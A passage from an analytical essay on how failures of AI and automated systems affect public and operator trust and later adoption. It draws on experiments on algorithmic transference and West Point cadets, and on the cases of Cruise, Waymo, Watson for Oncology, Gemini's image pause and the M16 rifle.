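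This is good news when a system is known to be better than its users, but with a partly tested system it also carries a risk. People who could adjust the model lost less satisfaction and confidence when they learned how it had performed, and the same effect could keep staff content with a system that should be withdrawn. Minor adjustments would not let staff correct the system either, since a clerk who can only move a referral two places up a queue cannot move it out of the wrong queue. The hospital should let clerks override the system completely and judge it by its errors, not by how satisfied they are.

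### Whether distrust spreads to other systems

A failure that turns people against unrelated systems is more worrying than one that makes an organisation's own staff wary for a while. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examined this wider effect in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the basic design, people read a news story about wrongly calculated benefits or false accusations of fraud. Half read that an algorithm was responsible and half that a person was. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person in a different government was to make the same kind of mistake.

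| What the second algorithm or person would do | Rating after an algorithm failed | Rating after a person failed | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Calculate social security (national sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Check for fraud (people in technology jobs) | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Calculate unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

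An effect size of 0.35 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story has about a 60 percent chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story. The effect is modest, and it was as large among people with technical jobs as among everyone else. After reading about an algorithm's failure, people also said they would be less likely to apply for benefits or consumer protection handled by another algorithm (*d* between 0.27 and 0.55).

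Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told participants that the systems were built by different contractors and had little in common, the gap almost vanished (4.64 against 4.45). It also disappeared when the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision.

Agencies should be careful with both remedies. If two states have bought the same product and it fails in one, people are right to infer that it may fail in the other, and telling them otherwise would mislead them. A human reviewer may reassure the public without catching many errors, as the Patriot cases showed.

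In the main comparisons, every group read about a failure, so they can show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but not how much reading about a failure lowered confidence. The studies also measured intentions a few minutes after people read the story, and those may not match what people later do. Someone who needs disability benefits, for example, may apply whatever they think of the software.

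The effects of a failure can spread to other companies for reasons that have little to do with trust. Longoni and her co-authors mention an algorithm that wrongly barred customers of the electronics chain Best Buy from returning goods. The error led to a class action against Best Buy and other companies that had automated their refund policies.

### Four kinds of setback

People who say that a failure "set the technology back" may mean that the organisation dropped the product, that the supplier failed, that the whole sector slowed down, or that the rules became tighter. These outcomes don't always occur together:

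| Case | The product | The supplier | The sector | The rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's driverless taxis | Dropped | Closed its taxi business | Grew, led by Waymo | California suspended Cruise and later tightened its rules |
| IBM's Watson for Oncology | Dropped | Sold much of its health business | Adopted other kinds of AI | No clear change |
| Google's AI images of people | Returned after six months | Continued to grow | Continued to grow | No clear change |
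| The M16 rifle | Repaired and kept | Continued production | Armies adopted similar rifles | Congress investigated |

Four well-known cases can show whether one outcome has to follow from another and which other causes were involved, but not how often each outcome occurs.

### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying Cruise's cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars to change their software, and lost its chief executive and about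 a quarter of its staff.

Cruise tried to return in stages. In 2024 it put its cars back on the road in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it, so the driverless service never resumed.

The crash started this sequence but does not fully explain it. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, so a more candid company might have kept its permits or regained them sooner. General Motors said it was leaving because of the time and money it would need to expand, and because the market was becoming more competitive. The growing competition suggests that Cruise had not set the whole sector back.

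Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, grew quickly. California approved its expansion into Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula in March 2024, little more than four months after suspending Cruise. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every seven months, according to company figures in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By September 2026 the service was open in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo also had problems during this time, including federal investigations into how its taxis behaved around school buses.

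Waymo's tenfold growth in 22 months is hard to reconcile with the claim that one company's failure put the technology "on ice", as the RAND researcher David Groves feared it might. Nobody can know, however, whether the Cruise crash slowed Waymo's growth or helped it by removing a competitor.

Public fear followed a different course from ridership. AAA, the American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, just after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, so a failure can frighten people. In the more recent surveys, however, the large rise came before the Cruise crash:

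| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 55 percent |
| Early 2023 | 68 percent |
| Early 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66 percent |
| Early 2025 | 61 percent |

AAA linked the rise in 2023 partly to crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver-assistance features. If that is right, distrust spread from one kind of system to another, as in the experiments on government algorithms. It did not stop adoption, because a taxi company needs only enough willing passengers to fill its cars. A hospital or an army cannot rely on willing participants in this way, because its system may affect every patient or everyone serving in a unit.

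Waymo's present difficulties also look more like ordinary business problems than lasting effects of Cruise's failure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, after a slow summer, but that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. An analyst who saw only the summer figures might have blamed the slowdown on public distrust.

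California did tighten its rules after the Cruise crash. A law passed in 2024 lets police report driverless cars' traffic violations to the state from July 2026. But San Francisco's firefighters had already complained about driverless cars blocking their way, so the state might have acted anyway. Tighter rules don't necessarily slow adoption either, since they can reassure city officials who would otherwise have refused the cars.

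### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. The system ranked possible treatments based on a patient's details. In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that a Danish hospital had dropped it after finding that the hospital's doctors agreed with only about a third of its recommendations. The next year STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described some recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". According to the documents, the developers had trained the system on a small number of invented cases rather than real ones. IBM sold the main data and analytics parts of its health business in 2022.

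Distrust clearly contributed to Watson's failure, but the system's benefits were also weak, and it might have failed even if doctors had trusted it more. A hospital in Bengaluru found that Watson agreed with its panel of specialists in 93 percent of breast cancer cases. The specialists learned little from that agreement, and they had no strong evidence that Watson was right in the remaining cases. Local practice was another obstacle, because a treatment that New York doctors prefer may be unavailable or uninsured elsewhere.

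MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on a separate project with IBM's Watson technology and then shelved it. It would be a mistake to count this as a second example of doctors rejecting a bad AI, though critics often combine the two cases. University of Texas auditors criticised how the centre had bought and managed the project, and said they were not judging whether the technology worked. The centre had also changed its records system, and the tool did not work with the new one.

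Hospitals did not give up on AI. By the end of 2024 the Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them authorised since 2018. But most analyse medical images, so the list can't show whether Watson made cancer doctors slower to accept AI advice on treatment. A failure may slow the adoption of one use of a technology without affecting others.

A product may stay in use even after critics expose serious weaknesses in it. Epic, for example, revised its sepsis model rather than dropping it. Hospitals could easily keep the model because it came inside records software they already used, whereas Watson was a separate purchase that somebody had to keep justifying.

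### Whether soldiers bypass tools they distrust

Both supporters and critics of fast fielding in the military worry about distrust. An article in War on the Rocks argues that operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and that "systems operators don’t trust get bypassed in the field". If so, fielding a poor system early could lose the time it was meant to save. But the article gives no example of soldiers bypassing an AI system.

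The closest experimental evidence concerns how an adviser's reputation, rather than an early failure, affects whether people change their answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time after hearing from a tested adviser and 4.6 percent after hearing from one still in testing. Members of the public of similar age and education changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

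Future officers may therefore make less use of a system they know to be partly tested. This could be healthy caution, and the cadets applied it to human analysts too. But they were answering a survey with no lives at stake, and none of them had seen the adviser fail in earlier work. Kahn and colleagues also cite a real case from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and they attribute the crew's rejection of it to extreme stress rather than to a history of system failures.

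After the Patriot losses in 2003, commanders restricted the batteries, but nothing in the inquiries suggests that crews had begun to ignore the system. In the first loss, the crew had trusted it too readily. The record may understate how often soldiers ignore a system, because that is harder to observe than a commander's order.

The usual analogy is the M16 rifle. Michael Hay writes in a Modern War Institute essay that American troops in Vietnam received it before anyone understood its flaws, with no cleaning kits and little training, and that jams in firefights eroded their trust. The jamming is well documented. The Army had changed to a gunpowder that made the rifle fire faster and left more residue, and early rifles lacked the chrome plating that would have protected the chamber from corrosion. A House subcommittee investigated in 1967 and condemned the Army's slowness to fix the ammunition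 problems.

The M16's later history makes it a poor example of lasting rejection. The Army plated the chambers, modified the mechanism, supplied cleaning kits and taught soldiers to maintain the rifle, partly with a comic-book manual. In February 1968 the Department of Defense reported that only 38 of 2,100 soldiers surveyed wanted a different weapon, and 35 of those wanted a shorter version of the same rifle. The true number may have been higher, because the department was asking its own troops about its own decision. But the rifle and its later versions remained in service for decades.

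Hay's other example, the first British tanks, also suggests that early failure need not slow adoption. Most of the tanks broke down or got stuck on the Somme in 1916, yet the British commander still asked for 1,000 more. In both cases the army badly needed the weapon and could improve it. The soldiers who suffered from the early versions gained nothing from the later success, so it does not justify how the US Army fielded the M16.

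The analogy also fails because bypassing is more likely with AI. An analyst can ignore a recommendation without telling anyone, while a soldier can't easily refuse the only rifle he has. The Pentagon could check whether this happens by comparing usage in units that had seen a system fail with usage in similar units that had not. Its January strategy already asks for usage figures. A drop in use would support the argument only if the system was still useful, because people also stop using tools that are slow or unnecessary.

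### Bringing a system back

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini assistant from making pictures of people after users got historically absurd results, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense. A senior executive hoped to restore the function within a couple of weeks, but it took six months.

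Google restored the function in August with a new image model, first for paying subscribers using English. It continued to block realistic images of identifiable people and any images of children. A year later it released a popular image-editing tool, and in October 2025 it reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini. The earlier failure evidently did not keep people away. The careful return may not be the reason, because the later tool was also much better and most people could try it for free.

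Google and the Army both found a specific cause and changed the product before asking people to rely on it again. Cruise also changed its software and returned cautiously, but its parent company stopped funding it before the public could decide whether to use it again. Uber had similarly resumed testing on a smaller scale nine months after the death in Arizona, then sold its self-driving unit in 2020, when the pandemic had badly damaged its main business. An organisation that plans to withdraw and repair a system if it fails therefore needs to set aside money for a period when the system is out of use but still costs a great deal.

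It also needs a way to show users the improvement. Users can check some improvements themselves, as when a soldier tests at the firing range whether his rifle still jams, or someone looks at a picture to see whether it looks right. But a passenger can't see that a rare fault in a driverless car is gone, and a clerk can't see that a system now misjudges one urgent referral in a thousand instead of five. The hospital would have to show the clerk the results of a new silent trial, and she would have to believe them.
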